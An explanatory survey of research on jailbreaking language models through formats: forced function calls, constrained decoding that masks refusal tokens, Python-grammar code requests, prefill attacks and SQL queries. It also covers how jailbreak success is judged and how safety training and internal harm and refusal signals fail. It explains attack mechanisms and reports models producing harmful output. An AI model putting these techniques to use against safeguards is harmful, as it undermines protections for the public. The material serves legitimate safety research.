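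A model forced to call the function could still refuse, because the argument was free text and the model could write "I'm sorry" in it. When Wu and colleagues added a note to the function's description telling the model to check for harm and apologise if it found any, the attack's success rate fell to 0% on all three models. The models could evidently recognise the harm and refuse inside the call, but they rarely did so without the note.

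In *Beyond the Prompt*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the 2024 attack on newer models with two sets of requests. With GPT-5.4, it succeeded on 48% of the first set and 59% of the second. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded on 26% and 5%. Their own attack, which can continue over several exchanges, reached 100% and 99% on GPT-5.4 and 98% and 91% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They set a fairly low bar for success, since a response needed only 3 out of 5 for harmfulness, whereas Zou and colleagues had required a 5 for QueryAttack. The attacker also needs a developer's access to the model, which someone typing into a chat window doesn't have.

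### How constrained decoding works

A forced function call settles what kind of reply the model gives, but constrained decoding controls every token. Suppose a developer wants weather reports that a program can read, each with a city and a temperature:

```json
{"city": "Paris", "temperature": 18.5}
```

Before discussing attacks, *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of ordinary structured output, a schema that requires text for the city and a number for the temperature.

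A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score, zᵢ. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the next token is a random draw from these probabilities. (In practice developers can also adjust how random the draw is.)

Constrained decoding adds a step before the softmax. The software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the forbidden tokens drop out. If A is the set of tokens that the schema allows, the new probability of an allowed token is

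p′ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ∈A exp(zⱼ)

and the probability of any other token is 0.

Imagine that the model has written the city and the word "temperature" but has no weather data. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only three tokens are in the running, with these invented scores:

| Next token | Score | Probability | Score after masking | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 5 | 93.6% | −∞ | 0% |
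| 18 | 2 | 4.7% | 2 | 73.1% |
| 20 | 1 | 1.7% | 1 | 26.9% |

Without the schema, the model would almost always write "unknown", but under the schema it reports 18 degrees nearly three quarters of the time. The software has removed the most likely token and divided its probability among the others in proportion to their original probabilities, while the model and the prompt have stayed the same.

The software can block a refusal in the same way. The reply has to start with a curly bracket, so the "I" of "I'm sorry" has a probability of zero, however high its score, and the model can't begin a reply with "I'm sorry". It can't stop early either, because the software also blocks the token that ends a reply until the record is complete.

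Some schemas still allow a refusal, however. The "city" field accepts any text, so a model could write "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" there, and the record would still be valid. A schema makes refusal impossible only if no field can hold one, as when every field takes a number or a value from a fixed list.

### Attacks through constrained decoding

Zhang and colleagues' attack uses the schema to get harmful answers. They tested it on 13 models and published the work at a computer security conference in November 2026. Its average success rate over five benchmarks was 94.3% on GPT-5, 94.7% on GPT-OSS 120B (an open model from OpenAI), 97.5% on DeepSeek-R1 and 99.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker must be able to set the schema, as developers who use these models through an API often can. The team says it left out Anthropic's models because the public API didn't offer this kind of constrained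 decoding.

They also tested guardrails, which are separate models that screen inputs for harm. A guardrail that read the schema lowered the averages on those four models by only about two percentage points. The same guardrail cut the average success of a simpler version of the attack on three other models from 95.8% to 7.9%.

Even with a stronger guardrail that checked the prompt and schema together, the main attack succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 99.8% without a guardrail. Both figures are for GPT-4o on a single benchmark, AdvBench, so they can't be compared directly with the results for GPT-5 and the other newer models. These guardrails also screened only the model's input, so the test doesn't show how many of the harmful answers an output filter would have caught.

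The main attack required the model to work out a disguised request, which was difficult for weaker models. On Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on only 24% of 50 requests, compared with 84% for the simpler version. As with ciphers, a small model's apparent safety came partly from failing to understand the request.

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) showed in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that a format restriction can weaken refusals even when the grammar contains nothing harmful. They asked ten models in plain words for malicious programs and required only that the reply be valid Python. The ordinary Python grammar they used rejects a refusal written as a normal sentence.

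| Models | Measure | No grammar | Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five run locally | Judged harmful | 54.9% | 81.8% |
| Five run locally | Code did what the request specified | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five reached by API | Judged harmful | 22.0% | 67.4% |
| Five reached by API | Code did what the request specified | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The second measure matters because a program can look malicious without doing what the attacker wanted. By that measure, the grammar more than tripled the success rate on the API models, but most requests still failed.

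The Python grammar allowed many harmless replies, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often wrote "pass", a statement that does nothing and so amounts to a refusal in code. When the researchers used a stricter grammar that excluded "pass", the share of GPT-5's replies judged harmful on one benchmark rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. Zhang, Lu and Li conclude that models have learned to refuse in sentences but not in code. That seems right, since a model that could refuse equally well in code could still have written many other harmless programs.

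Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prefix-Tree in Structured Output Interfaces for Enhancing Jailbreak Attacking*, used constraints to block a model's refusals as they appeared. They reported average success rates of 98%, 96% and 72% on three benchmarks with five older open models. These figures are less certain than the others. Zhang and colleagues dispute that the method works on the software named in the paper, because they say that software doesn't support the kind of rule the method needs. Zhang, Lu and Li tested the method as a comparison and got an average success rate of about 30% on their local models, below the 54.9% for plain requests. However, their requests were for malicious code, which may suit the method less well.

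### What the model writes when it is free

When software forces the opening tokens of a reply, those tokens are weak evidence about instruction-following, because the model could not refuse at that point. The text it generates freely afterwards should be assessed separately. The multiple-choice questions, the BreakFun prompts and the optional function calls are better evidence, because the model could have refused from the first word.

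Zhang and colleagues looked at both parts in an example with Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model. When asked directly, the model was almost certain to refuse. Requiring a reply in JSON roughly halved the probability of a refusal. When the schema also forced harmful wording into the reply, direct refusals vanished and a harmful answer became easier to reach, but harmless continuations were still very likely. Harmful continuations became the most probable only after further steps.

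Prefilled answers allow a larger test of the same thing. A user writes the start of the model's reply, for example "Sure, here is a recipe for tomato soup:", and the model continues from there. No grammar constrains the rest of the reply, so the model can still refuse. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters), and some companies' APIs also support it.

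*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models on 179 harmful requests, many of them about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It used 23 kinds of prefilled opening, each in five wordings. For most of the large recent models, at least one of the 115 openings worked on nearly every request. Size made little difference within most model families.

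With this many attempts, some would succeed even without prefilling, so the team also sent each plain request 115 times. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer at least once to 83% of these requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models resisted the repeated plain requests much better, and prefilling made a large difference for them.

Forcing a model to begin its reply with agreement was usually not enough to make it comply. A general opening such as "Sure, I can help you with that" succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests across six models, even though a request counted as a success if any of the five wordings worked. Openings that named the topic of the request reached 47.1%, and the best kind reached 73.7%. Struppek and colleagues partly attribute the success of prefilling to shallow safety training, which mainly affects the first words of a reply, but these differences suggest that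 the content of the opening also matters, not just its agreeable tone.

Some reasoning models could recover from a harmful start. When the team prefilled the reasoning that GPT-OSS 120B writes before its answer, the full set of openings worked on only 25% of requests. The model usually explained briefly why it couldn't help and then refused. When the team left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer, the openings worked on at least 99% of requests.

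Several other models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote detailed harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count these cases as successful attacks, which makes sense for security because an attacker who runs the model can read its reasoning. The cases are less clear as evidence of obedience, because the model continued text that someone else had started but declined the request in its answer.

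## How far can the reported success rates be trusted, and do they hold for current models?

A reported success rate depends on how the researchers judged the responses and how many attempts they allowed, and either choice can change it several-fold. The rates for SQL-query jailbreaks on models from 2024 remain high after a rough correction for the judge's mistakes. They may not hold for the best-defended models of 2026. No attack succeeded against those models in one large test, but the test has no separate figure for SQL queries.

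### What counts as a success

The simplest way to score a jailbreak is keyword matching, which counts an attack as a success if the response contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't help". *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with two others, using eight attacks, 50 harmful requests and three small open models. One of the attacks translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the replies back into English. Its success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching, 62.7% with a classifier trained on people's preferences between responses, and 2.7% with a language model that graded how specific and convincing each reply was.

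Much of the gap came from replies that neither refused nor helped. In 31 of its 50 final responses, Vicuna only translated the request back into English. A harmless equivalent would be asking in Zulu for a tomato soup recipe and getting the reply "A recipe for tomato soup."

The language model was sometimes the more lenient judge. On DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the language model. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the responses, so their results show how far the judges disagree but not which is right.

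Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, did have human labels. They collected 330 responses that GPT-4o mini gave to a range of jailbreaks, leaving out explicit refusals. They labelled a response a success only if it understood the original request and answered it completely, and 73 of the 330 passed. They then ran the judging methods from earlier papers on the same responses. The error rates they report imply these success rates:

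| Judging method | Responses labelled successful | Share of those labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 22% | – |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 0% | – |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 69% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 93% |
| CodeAttack's method | 35% | 46% |
| PastTense's method | 42% | 40% |
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 24% |

One set of responses could therefore yield a success rate anywhere from 0% to 92%. The gaps would be smaller if the set included refusals, which are easy to recognise. JailMeter's own figure makes it look better than it is, because the team that built it also chose the criterion and labelled the data.

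The CodeAttack row is the most relevant to format-based jailbreaks. CodeAttack's scoring method, in which a language model rates each response from 1 to 5, counted about 115 successes in this test, while the human readers counted 73. QueryAttack also used a 1-to-5 scale, so its success rates may include some incomplete answers. But its judge was GPT-4, whereas Huang and colleagues ran most of the methods on the weaker GPT-4o mini, and the choice of judge model can greatly affect the results.

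*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods on the same 330 responses and on another 400 with human labels. Five of the methods ran on a single model, a version of Qwen with its refusals removed. On the 330 responses, StrongREJECT's F1 score was 85.0%, compared with 37.5% in the JailMeter paper. Huang and colleagues attributed the lower score to abstract criteria that made the judge too cautious, but both tests used the same written criteria. The lower score may have come from GPT-4o mini's tendency to avoid labeling harmful text as a success, a problem that Mu's choice of model should have reduced.

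The most accurate method in Mu's comparison was JADES, which breaks the request into smaller questions and checks whether the response answers each one. It counted 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes among the 330 responses, and 5.8% in the other set. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, did worse. More than a third of the attacks it counted as successes among the 330 had failed.

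A paper that counts partly harmful answers as successes can also report a rate many times higher than one that doesn't, even if the models' answers are the same. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven small open models with 250 prompts each. The success rate was 29.1% if partly harmful answers counted and 2.6% if only fully harmful ones did. For prompts with disguised wording, the rates were 62.3% and 7.1%. Counting partly harmful answers isn't necessarily wrong, because a partial answer to a question about weapons could still be dangerous.

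Human reviewers also disagree about how to label responses. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe overall, but only 0.63 on how much practical help it gave.

### Attempts multiply the judge's mistakes

Extra attempts raise success rates and can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points on Vicuna. When they gave DeepInception five responses per request instead of one and cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, DeepInception led by 50 points.

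They also sent each plain request, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 100 times at a common default setting for randomness. No request had succeeded with one attempt under either keyword matching or the language-model judge. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching and 50% under the language-model judge. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so part of the rise reflects mistakes by the judges.

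Such mistakes can inflate the success rate when researchers count a request as answered if any attempt works. A later attempt can make up for a harmful answer the judge missed, but one harmless answer wrongly marked as harmful makes the request a success whatever happens on the other attempts. If a judge had JADES's 3.9% false-positive rate and its errors were independent, ten failed attempts at one request would produce at least one false success about a third of the time.

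The SQL results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet are vulnerable to this problem. Yoosuf and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts, and most of the SQL prompts drew neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Such replies are the hardest for a judge to classify. Human checks of the study's judge found errors in both directions, but these are less likely to cancel out when up to ten attempts are allowed.

The YAML results give a rough idea of how many successes could be the judge's mistakes. Claude refused only 56.7% of the YAML prompts, leaving more than 600 replies that weren't refusals. If the team stopped at the first success, the judge counted only 20 of these replies as successes. Even if all 20 were mistakes, it wrongly counted only about 3% of the replies. At that rate, about a dozen of the 141 SQL successes would be false. SQL replies may have been harder to judge, but the error rate would have to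 be many times higher to explain the SQL result.

Some testing choices lower the reported success rate instead. A strict judge misses real successes, trying each request only once leaves out those that would have worked on a second try, and a badly chosen version of an attack can make the whole method look weak. Published rates are still more likely to be too high than too low, because the people who report them usually designed the attack and tuned it beforehand.

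### What happens when someone else repeats the attacks

Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the published success rates of the attacks they adopted for their benchmark. They give three likely reasons: papers define success differently, many of the attacks are several years old, so newer models may resist them better, and an attack tuned against one model often works less well on others.

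Huang and colleagues repeated 11 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models, using a smaller version of JailMeter as the judge. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within each family. Some small models also had low rates, but this was because they couldn't follow the more complicated prompts and gave confused or irrelevant answers.

The lower success rates on newer models are good evidence that developers have made progress against known attacks. They are weaker evidence of progress against unfamiliar ones, since developers can train on any attack that researchers have published. JSON may have been a familiar attack and SQL an unfamiliar one, if Yoosuf and colleagues are right that Claude resisted JSON because it was already common in public jailbreaks.

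Several attacks did much worse in these tests than in their original papers, particularly those that restate a request, split it up or revise it many times. Each change can move the prompt further from what the attacker wanted. A request for a tomato soup recipe might become a question about the history of soup, and a lenient judge would count the model's answer as a success. Structured queries can also change the meaning of a request, because a language model has to turn it into fields and conditions. Yoosuf and colleagues guarded against this by having their judge compare each response with the original request.

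### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A judge can count a response as a successful jailbreak even when its content is wrong. Few evaluations check whether harmful instructions would work, partly because doing so takes experts and can itself be dangerous. Researchers instead ask harmless questions with known answers and measure whether a jailbreak lowers the model's accuracy.

Nikolić and colleagues called this loss of capability a "jailbreak tax" in 2025. They trained models to refuse questions with easily checked answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then tested whether jailbreaks recovered the correct answers. Work of this kind suggested that complicated jailbreaks made models considerably less capable. This offered developers some comfort, since an attacker who got past the refusals would get poorer help.

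*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much less reassuring results for newer models. The team, at Anthropic, ran five models on five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology, using 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, or 20.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points.

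Much of the difference arose because Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, so Haiku couldn't answer questions written in them. Jailbreaks based on role-play or inserted instructions reduced performance much less in the models above Haiku.

Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce the models' accuracy more. The rank correlation between the number of tokens a jailbreak added to the input and the loss of accuracy was 0.69, where 1 would mean that every longer jailbreak caused a greater loss. The correlation was 0.59 among ciphers and 0.72 among the other jailbreaks, so the difference between the two groups doesn't explain it. The models also lost more accuracy on questions that needed reasoning. On average, they lost 21.8% of their accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a test that mostly required recalling facts about biology.

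Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the strongest attack in the study, uses many automated trials to find a prefix that gets a question past the separate classifiers that screen a conversation. It got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers and lowered the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%.

These results probably understate the loss in longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, but a real attacker might not find the best way of asking. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without its usual refusals lost 40% on average.

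The 28 jailbreaks offer only indirect evidence about SQL. A short query adds few tokens and needs no decoding, so the correlation suggests that a capable model would lose little accuracy when answering one. A layered attack that also encodes the words should reduce accuracy more, especially in a small model. An easy test would be to put the same biology questions into SQL and count the correct answers.

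### Where models stood in late 2026

*aiXamine* (2026) provides the closest like-for-like comparison with the models in the query studies. It scores models out of 100 for resistance to several attacks. Against ciphers, Claude 3.5 scored 71.55 and Claude 4.5 scored 99.88, while GPT-4o scored 64.85 and GPT-5 scored 96.80. The newer Claude and GPT models also did better against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps revising the prompt until it works. Claude's score rose from 41 to 96 and GPT's from 5 to 75. But Gemini 3 scored 96.15 against ciphers and only 20 against PAIR, so resistance to a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

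*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of the leading companies' models. The team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, built its attacks by combining techniques from a set of 67, one of which puts the prompt into JSON, YAML or XML. It generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an expert chose another 500. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The team called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas.

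| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

The judge's errors are far too small to explain the gap between companies. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks. They estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

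Claude and GPT may have given some harmful answers even where the table shows zero. The team dropped any combination that worked on fewer than half of the first eight requests in an area, so an attack that succeeded a third of the time would usually have been dropped. The test also covered only the areas where companies have worked hardest on their safeguards, and it left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It measured whole products, including any filters around the model, so it can't show whether the models themselves had become better at refusing.

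*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) also reports that its attack was much less effective on GPT-5.6 Sol than on the models tested earlier, in May 2026. The older attacks used for comparison either failed or were blocked by a safeguard before reaching the model.

Open-weight models vary more. Maple and colleagues tested eight of them with 11 kinds of attack, using 264 requests across 11 areas of harm. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The average rise was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, which implies that the rate hardly changed on average for the five larger ones, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, perhaps because they recognised the jailbreak or misread it.

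The most effective attacks in this benchmark were role-play, templates and a category called "Wrappers and Schemas". Structured formats therefore still rank among the more effective attacks on open models, although overall success rates were far lower than in the query studies. The smaller models may account for most of the successes, but Maple and colleagues are holding back each model's results by category until they can give margins of error.

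*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Reflection's own model, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models. About half the test conversations included attempts to get around the model's refusals. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. On requests about biological weapons, the rate was 83.3% for Beam, 63.0% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Reflection counts any attempt to answer as a failure, even one that leaves out the harmful details, so the other models' failures weren't all dangerous. Beam also had an advantage because it was rewarded in training under much the same scoring rules as the test.

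Other results show that success rates depend heavily on the attack. The Qwen3.5 models in *aiXamine* scored above 99 out of 100. But Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *JailBound* that 60.6% of the attacks they had developed on an older Qwen model worked on Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller member of the same family. In *SoK* (2026), CodeChameleon, the code-completion attack from early 2024, still succeeded 62% of the time on an AI agent without added defences.

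None of these evaluations gives a separate success rate for SQL queries, so they can't show whether the 2025 results still hold for that format. The function-call and constrained-decoding attacks on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 succeeded more than 90% of the time, so some format-based jailbreaks continued to work on much newer models than those in the query studies. But both attacks require developer access, and a SQL query doesn't. A direct test would only need to rewrite the 159 requests that Yoosuf and colleagues used as SQL and send each one once to current models, with the plain versions for comparison.

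## Why does refusal training miss a request it would catch in plain language?

Developers seem to have taught refusal mainly with requests in ordinary language, and the training carries over only partly to queries and code. This is the usual explanation, and it probably accounts for much of the problem, but not every case. Models sometimes detect that a request is harmful and answer anyway, because another instruction outweighs the refusal or because the reply has already begun in a way that makes refusing unlikely. Measurements inside small open models suggest that code formats can weaken both the recognition of harm and the tendency to refuse, though none of those measurements covers SQL.

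### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails in two ways. One is mismatched generalisation, in which a model has an ability that its safety training didn't cover. Pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training, so a model may read Base64 or SQL fluently without having seen a refusal in either. It then treats a harmful request in that notation like any other request.

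In competing objectives, the safety training applies, but another training aim outweighs it. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and some training, such as InstructGPT's, penalises drifting too far from the original language model. A prompt can set these aims against safety training by asking for something harmless that makes refusal awkward. If a user asks for a tomato soup recipe and wants the reply to start with "What a lovely idea!", the model will probably comply, and a refusal would then be a strange way to continue.

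Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests in plain English. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of them when told to start with an enthusiastic opening, and to 6% when told to start with "Hello!" It gave harmful answers to 25% under rules that excluded the usual language of refusal, and to none when those rules were reversed. These results support the competing-objectives explanation, since the requests were in ordinary language, although the gap between 22% and 6% is only five answers.

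Wei and colleagues' evidence for mismatched generalisation is less clear-cut. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64, 9% when only the request was, and 6% when only the reply was. If unfamiliar input alone explained the failures, encoding only the request should have worked about as often as encoding both. They conclude that encoded input matters more than encoded output, but on GPT-4 the difference was a single request (three against two), and on Claude v1.3 encoding only the reply worked once while encoding only the request never worked.

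Requests for JSON output fit both explanations. Wei and colleagues list them under mismatched generalisation, but they put demands about style under competing objectives, and one of their style attacks asked for JSON. Their two JSON attacks succeeded on 53% and 34% of requests with GPT-4, and on 0% and 9% with Claude.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives a third explanation, that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model without safety training tends to continue harmlessly after such an opening. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording,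 when the researchers supplied the start of a refusal.

They then compared the chat and base versions on harmful answers that another model had written. For the token at position k, they calculated

D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<k₎) ),

where x is the request, y₍<k₎ is the harmful answer up to that point, and π gives each model's probabilities for the next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once past the opening, the chat model continued a harmful answer much as the base model would have.

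Ordinary training does little to teach a model anything beyond starting its reply with a refusal. The example replies people write don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. When the model is trained on its own replies, those replies already start with a refusal, so the training rarely penalises what would follow a harmful opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a standard training method still had much less effect on harmful text deep in a reply. A staged curriculum suppressed such text 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100, so shallow refusals are at least partly a product of the training method.

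Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied why models seldom recover from an agreeable start. When its reply was made to begin with "Sure, here is", a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters refused 3% of harmful requests instead of 100%. Those words can't have changed the model's internal reading of the request, because it had already processed the request when it reached them. Strengthening the harm signal during the first half of the reply raised the refusal rate to 42%, about the same as strengthening it throughout. Applying double the strength during the second half raised the rate to only 6%.

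Kwon also stopped the early part of the reply from drawing on the supplied opening. In a base model, which has no safety training, this cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while a matched control left them at 64%. The opening therefore seems to work mostly through ordinary text prediction. That is half of what Wei and colleagues meant by competing objectives, so the shallow-training explanation partly describes the same failure more exactly. Kwon did most of the causal tests on very small models, and larger ones may recover better.

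### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions about what should happen to refusals.

| Explanation | A query that leaves the reply open | A plain request with a demanded format |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | Fewer refusals, because safety training didn't cover such inputs | Little change, unless that training lacked refusals in the format |
| Competing objectives | Little change from the syntax alone | Fewer refusals, especially if the format has no place for one |
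| Shallow safety training | Fewer refusals only if the query changes how the reply begins | Fewer refusals if the format fixes the opening |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 7.9% of the SQL queries even though it could have replied in any form, which looks like mismatched generalisation. But many of the queries also contained extra conditions, so competing objectives may have contributed. The multiple-choice results fit the other two explanations better, because adding a refusal option made a large difference to three of the four models.

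Mismatched generalisation doesn't easily explain one result. Claude refused 83.8% of prompts in Sylph, one of the invented notations that Yoosuf and colleagues tested, so an unfamiliar notation isn't enough to prevent refusals. Perhaps the definition of the notation in each prompt made Claude work out the meaning more explicitly, or Sylph resembles formats that the training covered.

Companies rarely publish their safety training data, which makes mismatched generalisation hard to test from outside. If the only evidence that the training missed a format is that the attack worked, then explaining the attack by that gap is circular. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could only confirm their hypotheses indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their two explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and said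 the causes were not well enough understood.

### Which words lead to a refusal

Zou and colleagues tried to find out which words in a prompt push a model towards refusing. Their method, contrastive input erasure, removes one token at a time and measures the effect on the model's preference between two possible first words, in this case "Sure" and "Sorry". The score for token i in a prompt x is

Sᵢ = [p(Sure | x) − p(Sure | x₋ᵢ)] − [p(Sorry | x) − p(Sorry | x₋ᵢ)],

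where x₋ᵢ is the prompt without that token. A negative score means that the token makes "Sorry" more likely relative to "Sure".

In their plain-English example, the phrase naming the harmful act pushed the model strongly towards refusal. When they rewrote the request in SQL, the harmful noun was still there, spelled normally, but most of the influence came from the word "method" and the syntax "WHERE NAME =", which favoured an answer.

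This is a useful illustration, but it doesn't establish a cause, and a single request can't show how often the pattern holds. A model might start its answer to a query with a column heading or a list, which a comparison of "Sure" with "Sorry" would miss. Removing part of a query can also break it, so the score may partly reflect the model's confusion. Zou and colleagues call the scores attention, but the method measures how much each token affects the output and doesn't examine the model's attention mechanism.

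### Harm and refusal inside the model

Other researchers have looked for signs of harm and refusal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The usual method is to average the activations for harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

v = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless).

Here h stands for the activations at a chosen token and layer, and v is a direction that separates the two groups. Researchers can measure how far a new prompt's activations lie along v. They can also add v to the activations or remove it to see whether the model behaves differently.

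*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that a single direction in each tested model's activations controlled refusal. Removing it largely disabled the models' ability to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results don't establish that the direction represents harmfulness.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the prompt was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the fixed markers that introduce the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak while the harm signal remained strong.

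*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested whether the harm and refusal directions were different by adding a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations along the harm direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by producing the words of a refusal. That would fit the findings on shallow safety training, but it leaves open whether these models have any deeper notion of declining.

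In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) traced the harm signal from the request to the start of the reply. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both inside the same role-play. When the role-play overcame a refusal, the signal still clearly separated harmful from harmless requests at the request, but the separation weakened just before the reply began. Reversing some of the internal changes caused by the role-play brought refusals back. This is good causal evidence that a model can detect harm in a request and still fail to refuse it. The finding may not extend to structured queries, because role-play leaves the request in plain English, where harm should be easiest to recognise.

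### What formats do to the two signals

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) studied 25 jailbreak types, including JSON attacks, on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each effective type, they calculated a jailbreak vector, the average change in activations that the jailbreak caused at the end of the request. Subtracting one type's vector from the activations usually stopped the other types too. When they subtracted one JSON attack's vector, 0% to 7% of previously successful jailbreaks still worked, depending on the model, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same size.

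This worked even between attacks that have different causes under Wei and colleagues' scheme. Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives may therefore produce similar internal states. If so, it might not be possible to tell from activations alone which one was at work.

Most successful jailbreaks also weakened the harm signal, but the size of the drop didn't predict how well an attack worked. One role-play attack lowered the signal relatively little on Qwen 14B and still succeeded 96.9% of the time. Ball and colleagues took their main readings at the end of the instruction, close to where other studies found the refusal signal, so they may have measured a mixture of the harm and refusal signals. When they averaged over all the tokens in the request, the drop was smaller in three of the four models.

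The most direct evidence on code comes from *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured harm and refusal separately in Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns in a Qwen model. The paper compared successful prompts from a role-play attack, PAIR (which rewords the request) and CodeAttack (which stores the request inside a program).

| Attack | Harm signal while reading the prompt | Refusal signal while reading the prompt |
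|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

By these measures, the CodeAttack prompts looked much like harmless ones. The harm signal then returned as the model wrote its answer, strongly for role-play and PAIR but only moderately for CodeAttack. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that the harm signal becomes clearer further into an answer, especially if researchers insert the markers that normally introduce a reply. A model may therefore detect the harm only after it has begun to comply, which is usually too late for a model with shallow safety training to refuse.

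PAIR succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, so either that signal doesn't settle the outcome or the measurement is imprecise. The result for code is also uncertain, because Chua and colleagues derived their prompt-side directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts in ordinary language. A program differs from those prompts in many ways, so a low reading could mean that the measure works poorly on code, and the model may still recognise the harm in some other way.

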